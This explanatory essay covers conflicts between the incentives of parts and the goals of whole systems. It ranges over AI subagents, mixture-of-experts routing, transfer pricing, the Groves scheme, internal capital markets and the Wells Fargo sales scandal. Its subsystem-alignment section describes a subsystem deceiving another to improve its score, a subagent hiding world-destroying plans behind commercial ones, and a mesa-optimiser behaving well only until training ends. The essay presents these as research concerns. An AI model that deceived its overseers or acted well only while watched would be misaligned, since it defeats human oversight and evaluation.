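# Hierarchies of AI components and the conflict between local incentives and the goal of the whole

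## What can go wrong when a system is built from parts

Many large systems divide their work among parts and have a coordinator that allocates tasks and resources. A company has divisions and a head office. Some large language models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. In newer AI products, one language-model agent delegates parts of a job to other agents. In all of these systems, a part can do well by its own measure while the whole does worse. Economists have long studied this problem among managers and staff. It also arises in machine learning, where the parts are mostly not people and many are not agents in any useful sense.

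Work is divided for practical reasons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might develop past human level, attributes the many layers of human organisations to limited communication, which restricts how much anyone can run from the centre. Division also lets many people work at once, and specialists can achieve together what a group of identical members could not. Collectives of AI agents might plan and decide more centrally than human ones do, but they will also have to coordinate specialists if specialised AI turns out to be more efficient.

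A *subunit* is a part of a larger system that somebody, or some training procedure, adjusts, trains or pays separately, such as a division, an expert or a subagent. The *allocator* divides work or resources among subunits, as a head office or a router does. The *global objective* is what the owners or designers want the whole system to achieve. A subunit's *local incentive* is the measure that determines its pay, its training or its selection. That measure is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal, as sales are for customer satisfaction. A proxy and its goal can move together for years and then stop doing so once somebody optimises the proxy hard, a pattern called Goodhart's law. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each subunit or decision contributed to a joint result, which is hard because people can often observe only the joint result.

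An expert inside a network is a block of numbers and has no wishes. Its "incentive" is only the pressure of a training algorithm, which shifts those numbers in whatever direction lowers a measured error. Where the expert's boundary lies is also partly the analyst's choice. A comment under *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* notes that a three-layer network that learns from rewards can be called a single agent or three agents passing messages, and the learning process is the same either way.

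*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out the philosopher Christian List's account, which reserves the word "agent" for an entity with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. An employee fits this definition, and can read the bonus scheme, work out what it will pay next year and plan around it. A language-model agent may also plan, whether or not it has wishes. An expert component cannot plan, but training can still shape it to exploit a bad measure, even if nothing in the system planned it.

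People tend to confuse two faults in systems built from parts. In the first, every subunit does something useful, but the allocator gives money or computing time to one that does less with it than another would. In the second, a subunit is rewarded for the wrong thing, so more resources only let it do more damage. Better forecasts of each part's returns will fix the first fault but not the second. The two faults also make each other worse, because allocators often rely on what the parts report about themselves. For example, a division manager whose bonus grows with the division's budget has a reason to overstate what the division could do with more money.

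### Two modules and one resource

Suppose two modules draw amounts x1 and x2 from a shared resource, and each unit drawn yields 12 − x1 − x2, which falls as their total use rises. Module 1 receives x1(12 − x1 − x2), module 2 receives x2(12 − x1 − x2), and the global objective is the sum of the two.

If module 1 is tuned on its own earnings while x2 stays fixed, its earnings stop rising where 12 − 2x1 − x2 = 0, so its best draw is (12 − x2)/2. Likewise, the best draw for module 2 is (12 − x1)/2. Both conditions hold only at x1 = x2 = 4, where a unit yields 4, each module earns 16 and the total is 32.

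Tuning the pair jointly gives a different answer. The total is X(12 − X), where X = x1 + x2 is the combined draw, and it peaks at 36 when X = 6.

| Draws (x1, x2) | Yield per unit | Module 1 earns | Module 2 earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 4.5, 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 | 33.75 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The middle row shows why local tuning moves the modules away from the joint optimum of 3 and 3. If module 1 moves from 3 to 4.5, its own earnings rise by 2.25 and module 2's fall by 4.5. Once both modules have adjusted, each earns less than it did at the start.

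This happens without malice or miscalculation, because each module's measure leaves out the loss it causes the other. For example, each further unit that module 1 draws reduces module 2's earnings by about x2. A charge of 3 per unit accounts for that loss, and local tuning then settles at 3 and 3. Rewarding each module for the difference its presence makes to the total also brings the combined draw back to 6.

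In the same setting, an error of allocation occurs when the measures are fine but the split between modules is wrong. Suppose a head office fixes the combined draw at 6 units, and module 2 now gets only half as much out of each unit as module 1. Equal shares yield 18 + 9 = 27, while giving everything to module 1 yields 36.

Overdrawing a shared resource is the more worrying version of the problem for AI agents that share an environment. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) lists it among the safety risks of such agents: under competitive pressure, individually rational agents may rapidly exhaust the resources they share.

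### Subsystem alignment

The same conflict can arise inside a single agent. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from the observation that there is no atomic act of thinking, so an intelligent system must consist of parts that are not themselves intelligent. Some of those parts may end up working against others, and subsystem alignment is the task of preventing that.

A deliberately crude design has two subsystems. The first forms beliefs and has accuracy as its goal. The second uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, its easiest way to get a good score may be to deceive the first.

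Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons someone might build an agent like that, the simplest being the need for subgoals. A system that builds houses has to split up the job, and one part is building stairs. A subagent whose only objective is stairs has no reason to leave room for the bedrooms. The subgoal has to "point back" to the main goal, so that stairs count only as part of a house. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same problem at greater length, gives a more serious example in which an agent that wants to save the world creates a subagent to make money. The subagent then proposes plans that look purely commercial but destroy the world for extra profit.

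It is hard to point a subagent at the goal of the whole system. Giving a subagent of a house-building system the entire goal would create a second house-builder inside the first and save no work, so the subagent has to receive something smaller that points to the goal. In practice this tends to be some estimate of success. The proxy problem then recurs at the level of the subagent, whose local incentive may reward convincing the rest of the system that the job is done rather than doing it.

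Search is the remaining source of conflict. Designers can split a problem only as far as they understand it, and after that they rely on trial and error. Machine learning does this routinely. For example, it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system itself. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that conflicts over explicit subgoals may be solvable. They worry more about search, because a rich enough space of candidates can contain some that are themselves optimisers.

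Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimiser and any optimiser it finds a mesa-optimiser. The base optimiser keeps whatever scores well on the cases it checks. A mesa-optimiser is only useful if it works on a simpler problem than the original, so its objective tends to be a rule of thumb that agrees with the base objective on the checked cases and differs from it elsewhere. For example, evolution selects for reproduction, but it has produced organisms that want many other things.

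In the worst case, a mesa-optimiser comes to model the base optimiser and performs well only to survive selection, until it detects that training is over. Testing is a weak defence against this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should print only 1s, whose code nobody can read. The longest possible wait before a program's first 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no feasible amount of testing alone can prove that the program will never print a 0. This does not show how often training produces such a mesa-optimiser, and a trained network is not a program picked at random.

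The most useful idea for designers in Demski and Garrabrant's essay is robustness to relative scale, which means that a design should not depend on its parts staying about equally capable. Generative adversarial networks are an ordinary example of how such dependence causes failure. One network produces images while another is trained to tell them from real ones, and if either gets too far ahead, the training signal disappears. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them. Nor should any allocator that checks the work of subunits more capable than itself.

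Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that its argument assumes subagents with long-term goals. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a narrow range of actions or a habit of using only normal methods. Shah gave the example of someone writing a post, who aims to make it good and hardly thinks about larger goals, yet does not recheck every word or try to fit as much information as possible into each sentence.

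Nobody in the thread answered Shah directly, but Garrabrant conceded part of the point to another commenter, who had asked how a belief-forming subsystem could be too strong. Garrabrant replied that, in the extreme case, such a subsystem might accept some inaccuracy now to gain control, then use that control to make the world more predictable by destroying whatever is surprising. But Garrabrant thought this "pretty unrealistic" and expected real failures to go in some random direction instead.

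The commenter nostalgebraist doubted that the problem required new theory. He argued that engineers already limit the harm a component can do by limiting its outputs, and that a model that only chooses which items to show a user could do little damage even if it were superhuman. David Manheim replied that the problem is that the full objective can't be passed to the subsystem, no matter how intelligent the subsystem is.

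Manheim's argument is stronger than Shah's on the narrow point, but it doesn't show that the damage must be large. Shah's remedy should work where designers can limit a subunit's time and actions. It helps less in the shared-resource example, where the modules have no long-term goals to restrain and the total still falls from 36 to 32.

### Agents made of agents

There is little theory for systems in which both the parts and the whole behave like agents. Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* calls these relations "horizontal" and finds no comparably good formalism for "vertical" ones, such as those between a company and its employees or a movement and its followers.

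In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a published conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit, who leads that group, argues for filling the gap and sets three requirements for a formalism. First, objects at every level must be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails this requirement because a contract is not an agent. Second, the formalism must be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflict between layers and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects must represent intentions in some way, which existing mathematics for composing actions does not do well.

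The hope is for a theory that improves on current ideas the way game theory improved on scattered advice about war and gambling. Kulveit suggests applying it inside AI models, among other uses. Training may produce parts that track helpfulness, harmlessness and other aims, and these parts then interact as the model changes. A good theory might even define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

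A reviewer of Kulveit's post agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as one agent, but was not convinced by the hierarchical frame and offered a toy test instead. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, one can still interpret each player as acting on purpose, as in a game of matching pennies, but not the pair, because no shared goal makes an even spread over all four outcomes the single best joint choice.

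Another commenter argued that a set of agents is a poor model of a human mind, expected the same to be true of early general AI, and asked whether the real question was simply the alignment of whatever is at the top. Kulveit replied that "top" in this sense has nothing to do with power, giving the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which is a composite agent but a weak one. This resolves the confusion about hierarchy, but leaves open whether thinking in terms of subagents helps predict anything about a mind or a model that couldn't be predicted from a description of its components.

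Later formal work has made that question more testable. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when its joint actions can be predicted by assuming they are rational and goal-directed. They build one model of the members and another of the group as a single agent, then check whether interventions on the members lead to matching results in both.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply it to actor-critic learning, a common design in which a critic learns to predict reward and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor on the critic's rating. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but they prove that the two together do in a one-step version. A local incentive can therefore differ from the global objective without being a fault, as long as the incentives together lead the system to pursue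 that objective.

Their second test simulates 1,000 citizens across five countries voting on how much to pollute. It measures how well treating each country as one agent predicts its pollution after citizens' preferences change. When voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others (the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism), the one-agent model cut the prediction error by 95% against a baseline that assumed no change. Under median voting, it cut the error by 88.6%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, its error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. The citizens' preferences follow one simple formula, so the percentages are weak evidence about real countries, but the ranking suggests that the rule for combining members' preferences strongly affects whether a group behaves like an agent.

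Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to meeting Kulveit's first demand. They represent every agent, part or whole, as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes the agent favours. A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The whole's distribution is a weighted product of the members' distributions, rescaled to sum to one. A member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own.

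With only two possible outcomes, members who differ can never all gain. The combined probability lies between theirs, so if both lean the same way, the more confident one loses. They can all gain when there are three outcomes. Suppose one member assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and another assigns 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. Combining these with equal weights gives about 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046. Their disagreement over the unlikely outcomes cancels, the outcome they both favour becomes likelier, and each member's expected welfare rises from about −0.386 to −0.381.

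Combining members by a plain weighted average never achieves this because, as Lee and colleagues explain, an average amounts to letting a randomly chosen member dictate. The same rule defeated the one-agent model in the voting simulation, though the two results use different standards. For some sets of members, no choice of weights lets all of them gain.

Another theorem is that an agent can gain from joining a larger whole while one of its own subagents loses. As a loose analogy, a merger that is good for a division of a firm may be bad for a team inside it, and the team's loss will not show up in the division's results.

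Other work uses active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it predicts or prefers. Kulveit pointed to this theory because it describes every level in terms of beliefs. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which several coupled active inference agents form a higher-level one. The signals between members then become internal states of the whole. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) relates the models of individual members to the model of the group.

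*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates fish that swim more slowly in darker water and follow their neighbours. Differences in speed across the school give an estimate of the direction in which the water darkens, though no single fish makes that estimate. With 64 fish, the estimate agreed closely with the true direction at the school's centre (a cosine of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). With 256 fish, the cosine fell to 0.54, as conditions varied more across the larger school. By 128 fish, the local estimates were also overconfident, with squared errors about three times what their stated uncertainty implied.

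A designer cannot yet use any of this work to decide how to pay a division or train an expert. Kulveit also wanted to describe one layer having goals about another, such as a firm that wants more loyal staff, but the model of Lee and colleagues has no obvious way to represent that. Lee and colleagues add that the components in their theory need not correspond to any circuit an engineer could find in a trained network.

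## Divisions of a firm: internal prices and internal budgets

Economists have had a working theory of how to manage a firm's divisions since the 1950s. In a divisionalised firm, each division has its own manager and profit account, and head office pays the managers largely according to those accounts. This becomes a problem when divisions trade with each other, because one division books the revenue from the finished product even if other divisions made most of it. In *Internal Pricing*, a study of how firms handle this trade, Baldenius (2009) points out that a division that gets no credit for its parts has little reason to make good ones.

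Head office can steer divisions through the prices at which they trade with one another, known as transfer prices, or through the capital it lets each invest. Both methods depend on facts that division managers know better than head office does.

### Transfer prices

Suppose an upstream division makes engines at a cost of 4 each and a downstream division sells them to customers at no further cost. Customers will buy q engines at a price of 20 − q each. The firm's profit is q(20 − q) − 4q, or q(16 − q), which peaks at 64 when q = 8.

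If the downstream division pays a transfer price t for each engine, its own profit is q(20 − q − t), so it buys (20 − t)/2 engines. An upstream manager who anticipates this maximises the upstream division's profit, (t − 4)(20 − t)/2, by setting t = 12. The downstream division then buys only 4 engines, and the firm's profit falls to 48. Economists call this double marginalisation. Each division adds its own margin and ignores how much that margin reduces the other's profit.

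*On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) gave the classic remedy. The transfer price should be the market price if an outside market exists. Otherwise it should be the upstream division's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which is 4 here.

| Transfer price | Engines sold | Upstream profit | Downstream profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
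| 8 | 6 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| 12 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 48 |

A price of 4 restores the firm's full profit of 64, but the upstream division now shows no profit. If nobody else can make the engines, closing the division would cost the firm all of that profit, yet the division looks worthless in its own accounts. Its manager also has no reason to improve it. Suppose new equipment costs 10 and cuts the cost of an engine from 4 to 2. The firm's profit before paying for the equipment would rise from 64 to 81, so the firm should buy it. But if the transfer price falls with the cost to 2, the upstream division still earns nothing on its engines and has to pay the 10.

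Marginal cost also has to include what a unit could have earned in another use. Suppose the upstream division can make only 6 engines, but the downstream division would ask for 8 engines at a price of 4. At 6 engines, marginal revenue is 8 per engine and the marginal cost of production is 4, so extra capacity is worth 4 per engine. That 4 is the *shadow price* of capacity, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. Adding it to the production cost gives a transfer price of 8, at which the downstream division asks for 6 engines. A shadow price can also divide a resource among several subunits, because each buys until another unit is worth no more to it than the price. The biases that steer work between experts in some language models act in much the same way.

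In practice, firms have often ignored Hirshleifer's rule. Bonin (1978), in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment*, noted that Western companies and planned economies more commonly used some form of average cost. Suppose the upstream division has spare capacity again, but also a fixed cost of 24. At a price of 8 it sells 6 engines and exactly covers its costs, so its accounts look healthy, but the firm earns 36 when it could earn 40. A price of 8 would be right if capacity ran out at 6 engines, so nobody can tell from the price alone whether it is the right one.

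The larger difficulty is that head office seldom knows the marginal cost of each product, so Baldenius considers Hirshleifer's result important in theory but of limited practical value. If head office asks the upstream manager for the cost, the manager has a reason to answer 12. Supplying divisions often set or influence the official cost figures, which come out too high.

Head office can instead let the two managers negotiate. If they know each other's costs, they should agree on 8 engines, because that leaves the most to share, perhaps 32 each. But the upstream manager still won't buy the new equipment. It costs 10 and adds 17 to the joint profit, but the upstream division gets only half of that gain, 8.5. Whoever invests pays the whole cost and then has to bargain over the gain, which economists call the hold-up problem.

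Baldenius finds that negotiation often works better than prices based on reported cost, despite hold-up. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* examines the case that should most favour cost-based prices, in which only the seller can invest. Under cost-based pricing, the seller keeps the gains from its investment but also charges a monopoly price, and the lost sales generally do more harm than hold-up would under negotiation.

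These models mostly assume that the managers know each other's costs, which makes it hard to explain why head office doesn't know them too. Baldenius drops this assumption and finds that some worthwhile trades fail, but that negotiation still often performs better. Baldenius advises head office to favour pricing rules that give more bargaining power to the manager with more private information and better opportunities to invest. This advice comes from models of a single deal in which managers care only about their own division's profit. Patient managers who expect to trade for years can largely avoid hold-up.

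Multinational firms may also depart from the efficient price to reduce their taxes. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* gives the example of Ford, which might put a low price on engines from Germany so that more of its profit appears in Mexico, where taxes are lower. The German managers could then feel cheated over their bonuses. A single price can't work well for both tax and pay, but a firm can keep separate figures for each.

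### Why divisions overstate their prospects

Capital budgeting raises the same information problem. Divisions propose projects, forecast what they will earn and compete for a limited sum. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (Harris, Kriebel and Raviv, 1982) criticised much of the earlier theory because its models gave managers no reason to lie. If managers didn't care who received the money, head office could get honest forecasts by asking for them.

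Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed the finance chiefs of 115 diversified European firms. About 71% agreed that division managers knew more about their businesses than head office did. About 56% agreed that managers preferred to run large divisions with more capital, and about 56% also agreed that managers tried to influence how head office allocated capital. Only 11% thought their managers would work harder if they ran independent companies. The finance chiefs therefore seemed much more worried about managers wanting to expand their divisions than about laziness.

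In a 2010 survey by Hoang and colleagues, nearly all the firms required detailed financial forecasts with each proposal, but only about a third of the finance chiefs considered the forecasts relatively reliable. About 51% said that forecasts of cash flow and project value were too high. These figures reflect finance chiefs' beliefs about other managers, and because only 11.6% of the firms approached replied, they describe one group of firms shortly after the financial crisis. *Opening the Black Box*, which compares planned with actual spending inside one multinational conglomerate, supports the general picture, since all the unit managers there systematically asked for more than they needed.

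Head office can discount every forecast by the usual exaggeration. Managers who expect this will exaggerate more, and anyone who reports honestly will lose funding. A better scheme would make honest reporting the most profitable choice.

### The Groves scheme

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would make division managers act as if they shared head office's goal. A rule that pays managers for correct decisions and fires them for wrong ones would work, but head office would have to know which decisions were correct. Paying each manager a share of the firm's total profit requires less information, but one manager's mistake then lowers everyone's pay.

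Groves proposed instead to measure each manager by the actual profit of the manager's own division, plus the profit that head office expects the other divisions to make given what it has been told, minus a fixed charge.

Suppose divisions A and B share 8 units of capital. A earns 12x − x²/2 from x units, and B earns 8y − y²/2 from y units. A further unit earns 12 − x in A and 8 − y in B. The best split makes these equal, which gives A 6 units and B 2. Another unit would then earn 6 in either division, so 6 is the shadow price of capital. A earns 54, B earns 14 and the firm earns 68.

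Head office does not know the 8 in B's formula and has to ask B's manager. If the manager claims 12, the two divisions look identical and each gets 4 units. B's true profit rises from 14 to 24, A's falls from 54 to 40, and the firm's falls from 68 to 64. A bonus based only on B's profit would therefore reward the manager for lying.

Under the Groves scheme, A's profit also counts toward the score of B's manager. Before the fixed charge, the manager scores 14 + 54 = 68 by telling the truth and 24 + 40 = 64 by lying. Honesty is the manager's best choice in general, because head office always picks the split with the highest total of reported profits. When B's manager is honest, that total equals the manager's own score, so head office picks the split that suits the manager best. The fixed charge does not change this, because it does not depend on what B's manager reports.

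The Groves scheme has an advantage over ordinary profit sharing, because honesty remains the best policy for B's manager even if A's manager lies. Suppose A's manager claims 16 instead of 12. Under profit sharing, B's manager would gain by claiming 12 to restore the right split. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* states formally that when managers do not mind effort, truth-telling is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme, meaning it is best whatever others do. Under profit sharing it is only an equilibrium, meaning it is best if the others are honest too.

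Head office can choose the fixed charge freely. If it charges B's manager 64, which is what A could earn with all 8 units, the manager's score is 4, the amount B adds to the firm's profit. This equals B's own profit of 14 minus the 10 that A loses by giving up 2 units, so B in effect pays 5 per unit of capital. By the same reasoning, A pays 3 per unit. Groves interpreted the scheme this way, as a set of capital prices that generally differ between divisions. A single price of 6 would also produce the right split if managers took it as given, but a manager whose report can change the price has a reason to distort the report.

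The scheme has several weaknesses, and collusion is perhaps the most obvious. If both managers agree to add 4 to the return they claim on every unit, the split stays at 6 and 2 and the firm still earns 68, but A's reported profit rises by 24 and B's by 8. With charges fixed in advance, B's manager then scores 24 more and A's manager 8 more. Groves ruled this out by assuming that managers choose their reports separately.

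Cost is another weakness. Before the fixed charges, the two scores add up to 136, twice what the firm earns. Groves treated the scores as indicators of success and set no limit on total pay. Head office can pay managers a small fraction of each score, but that also shrinks the reward for honesty. At 1%, the lie costs B's manager 0.04, and a manager who enjoys running a division with twice the capital may accept that loss. Groves acknowledged that the theory assumes people will act for an extra penny.

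The original proof also leaves out managers' dislike of effort. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* adds it and finds that, in a setting without uncertainty, a reinterpreted version of the scheme still gives each manager a dominant strategy, but profit sharing generally loses even its weaker guarantee. The original proof also assumes that divisions affect each other only through head office's decisions, which is false when they share a brand, a factory or a research laboratory. In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) studied firms whose divisions depend on each other and whose head office must also set prices and the level of company-wide research.

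Harris and colleagues combined budgets with internal prices. Head office publishes a schedule of transfer prices, and the price each division picks determines how much of the resource it receives. The manager gets a fixed sum minus the cost of that resource. The manager therefore pays for a large budget, which isn't the case with an ordinary request for funds.

Firms mostly rely on cruder methods. In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, 73% of finance chiefs said that linking managers' bonuses to the whole firm's results was very or highly important for getting honest forecasts. The same rating was given by 69% to proposals that head office could verify, by 53% to demanding a higher return than the true cost of capital, and by only 44% to audits after the investment. An audit can show that a forecast was wrong, but often not whether the manager lied or had bad luck.

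### Do head offices pick winners?

If head office can learn enough about its divisions, it may allocate capital better than outside investors would. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) makes the best-known case for this. Head office can take cash from one division and give it to another with a better project, while a bank can refuse a loan but cannot move cash between borrowers. Stein called this winner-picking and argued that it creates value even when the firm as a whole cannot raise more money. In the example above, moving from an equal split to 6 and 2 raises profit from 64 to 68 with the same 8 units. Stein's model also implies that head office may do this better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects.

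Winner-picking can still weaken the incentive to earn money. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) argues that merging two firms improves resource allocation but weakens incentives for effort, and traces both effects to head office's need for information from managers. About 43% of the finance chiefs in the European survey thought their divisions would act more entrepreneurially as independent companies.

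Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, tried to explain why a head office might subsidise its weak divisions. A chief executive's desire to run a large firm does not fully explain this, because such an executive should still prefer a large firm that is also valuable. Their model therefore adds the ambitions of division managers.

Each manager splits their time between running a division and seeking better job offers elsewhere. Neglecting a weak division loses less output, so its manager spends more time seeking offers and then needs a reason to stay. The chief executive could offer the manager cash, but it would come from a budget they would rather spend on other things, such as travel. Giving the division extra capital instead costs the chief executive less, because outside investors bear most of the cost. The strong division loses some capital, but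 its manager is doing well enough to stay anyway.

The model also implies a limit on this misallocation. Let γ be the fraction of a division's output that its manager enjoys as a private benefit, and φ the chief executive's fraction. A further unit of capital will earn at most 1 + γ/φ times as much in the strong division as in the weak one. If both fractions are 2%, the limit is 2. In the earlier example, a ratio of 2 would mean an equal split and a profit of 64 instead of 68. If the chief executive cared about all of the output, as an owner would, φ would be 1 and the limit would be 1.02.

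Two weak divisions do not produce the same waste, because taking capital from either would mean paying its manager more to stay. The model therefore predicts the most waste when a firm has both a strong and a weak division and its chief executive has little stake in the firm's value.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, reached a similar prediction with a different model, in which divisions can invest in ways that help each other or in ways that mainly help themselves. NBER's summary of an earlier draft, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), gives the example of Gucci's handbag and perfume divisions, either of which could raise its own profit by running down the brand they share. When divisions have very different prospects, managers are more tempted by selfish investments, and head office may have to move capital towards the weaker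 division to keep it cooperating. This transfer can be the cheapest way to prevent a larger loss, even though it looks wasteful.

Rajan and colleagues tested the model on 108,050 yearly records of business segments in US firms from 1979 to 1993. On average, diversified firms were worth 9.6% less than comparable single-business firms, though some were worth more. Firms whose divisions had more varied opportunities misallocated more capital and traded at larger discounts. However, misallocation may not explain the whole 9.6% gap.

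Other studies found the same pattern in investment. Scharfstein and Stein cite Shin and Stulz (1998), who found that a division's investment depended on the cash flow of unrelated divisions, and that transfers between divisions did not depend on which had the best opportunities. Scharfstein (1998) measured opportunity by Q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the replacement cost of their assets. Independent firms invested more when their industry's Q was high, but divisions of conglomerates hardly responded. Divisions responded more in firms whose top managers owned more of the equity. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's model better than the one by Rajan and colleagues, which does not include the chief executive's stake.

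The main objection is selection bias. Conglomerates do not acquire or keep divisions at random, and Chevalier (1999) argued that their divisions may differ from independent firms in ways the data do not show. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (1999) replied by following the same divisions before and after conglomerates spun them off. A division's investment tracked industry Q much more weakly before the spin-off than after it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different businesses, but it does not remove selection bias entirely, because firms choose which divisions to spin off and may choose those they have funded badly.

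Measurement is a separate problem, because an industry's average Q may be a poor guide to one division's opportunities, and a noisy measure makes investment look less responsive to them than it is. *Revisiting Internal Capital Market Efficiency* objects to judging every firm by industry averages, since firms in the same industry can have different prospects. Dai, Giroud and colleagues, in *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, show that a well-run firm should also consider each division's risk. Funding a safe division with modest returns could then be sensible, even though a test based on productivity alone would count it as a subsidy.

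The European survey gives this objection some support. About 83% of finance chiefs rated head office's strategic information as very or highly important in allocating capital, and 79% rated the division manager's ability that way, compared with 70% for a project's internal rate of return, the most popular financial measure. Outside researchers can see little of this information, so some of what they call misallocation may reflect facts they lack. Some of the misallocation may also be favouritism, which a head office could easily present as strategy.

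*Opening the Black Box* examined records from inside a conglomerate and found that more powerful and better-connected managers received larger shares of unexpected cash. They raised investment about 40% more than less powerful managers, and differences in ability did not explain the gap. This is direct evidence that influence affects budgets, though it comes from a single company.

Doerr, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *International trade and the allocation of capital within firms*, study how foreign competition might restrain such managers. In their theory, managers overstate their costs to obtain more capital, and competition makes this harder to sustain. They tested this with the surge of Chinese imports into the United States and found, as predicted, that competition improved the allocation of capital and narrowed the conglomerate discount. Selection alone does not easily explain why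 the discount would narrow when foreign competition increases.

Good evidence also supports winner-picking. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that US conglomerates shifted resources between industries in response to shocks to the financial sector. Internal capital markets may therefore be most useful when banks and outside investors are least able to move money.

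Hoang and colleagues found both patterns among their European firms. Finance chiefs said they often moved capital from divisions with plenty of cash to divisions with better opportunities. Many also said the final allocation was more even than financial criteria would suggest, mainly because staff and outsiders treat a division's budget as a sign of its future. They could take a deep cut to mean that head office has given up on the division.

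In firms whose finance chiefs reported serious conflicts with division managers, head office kept more decisions for itself. Only 32% of capital spending went ahead without head office's explicit approval, compared with 44% in other firms. These firms also tended to limit a division's investment to the cash it generated. This gives managers less reason to exaggerate their forecasts, but it also prevents head office from moving capital to where it would earn the most.

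## Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, left its biggest division to run itself. This division, the Community Bank, managed the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Its leaders worked under a company motto, "run it like you own it". Between 2002 and 2016, the division's staff opened millions of accounts and other products that were fraudulent or that customers had not authorised.

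The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), in which the bank's independent directors drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* adds what the bank admitted in 2020 to settle criminal and civil cases.

### From customer relationships to unauthorised accounts

The bank's stated goal was a "full and long-lasting relationship" with each customer. It could not measure this directly, so it used a proxy, the average number of products per household. The proxy was reasonable at first, because people who trust a bank tend to use more of its products. From at least 2000, the bank published the figure as proof that its strategy of selling more to existing customers was working, and some executives' pay depended partly on how much the figure grew.

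The figure included products whether or not anyone used them. The bank usually closed an empty checking account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay in the count for up to four years. When the division's leaders later developed a count of active products, they found that as many as 10% of the counted accounts had gone unused in the past year. According to the Department of Justice, the bank never published the new figure, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales.

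The division's leaders based annual sales plans on the growth they wanted. They called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Regions passed the targets down to districts and branches, and managers at each level ranked the people below them.

| Level | Measure | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Products per household | Reputation with investors, part of some executives' pay |
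| Regional president | Region's sales against plan | About 20–25% of the requirements for a bonus |
| District manager | District's sales against plan | A third of the requirements for a bonus |
| Branch banker | Products sold per day | Bonus, performance rating, chances of promotion |

In early 2012, a banker could earn $250 a quarter for about 9 qualifying sales a day, $500 for about 11, and $800 for 13. Every January the division set higher daily targets, so bankers held back December accounts until January and signed up friends and relatives; one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

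Some bankers went further and opened accounts without asking the customer. The bank tried to protect quality by giving credit only for accounts that received a deposit, and bankers responded by moving money from the customer's existing account into the new one. The bank also surveyed customers about service, so some staff entered false phone numbers to keep surveyors from reaching customers who might complain. The division required at least 87.5% of new accounts to receive a deposit. In Arizona, the regional head told a district manager to treat that minimum as the target, because insisting on 100% would reduce sales.

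Wells Fargo also based each year's sales targets on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers want 900, and the target rises by 5% a year while demand stays the same. The branch has to sell 150 unwanted products in the second year and about 203 in the third. Unwanted sales double in two years, while the target rises by only about 10%.

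The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives the best-known figures in its *Consent Order* (2016), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings. The bank's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015 identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers *may* not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred some $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the card accounts had incurred $403,145. The CFPB itself made a more cautious finding of hundreds of thousands of unauthorised deposit accounts and tens of thousands of unauthorised card applications. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over these practices since the start of 2011. The Department of Justice adds that the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016.

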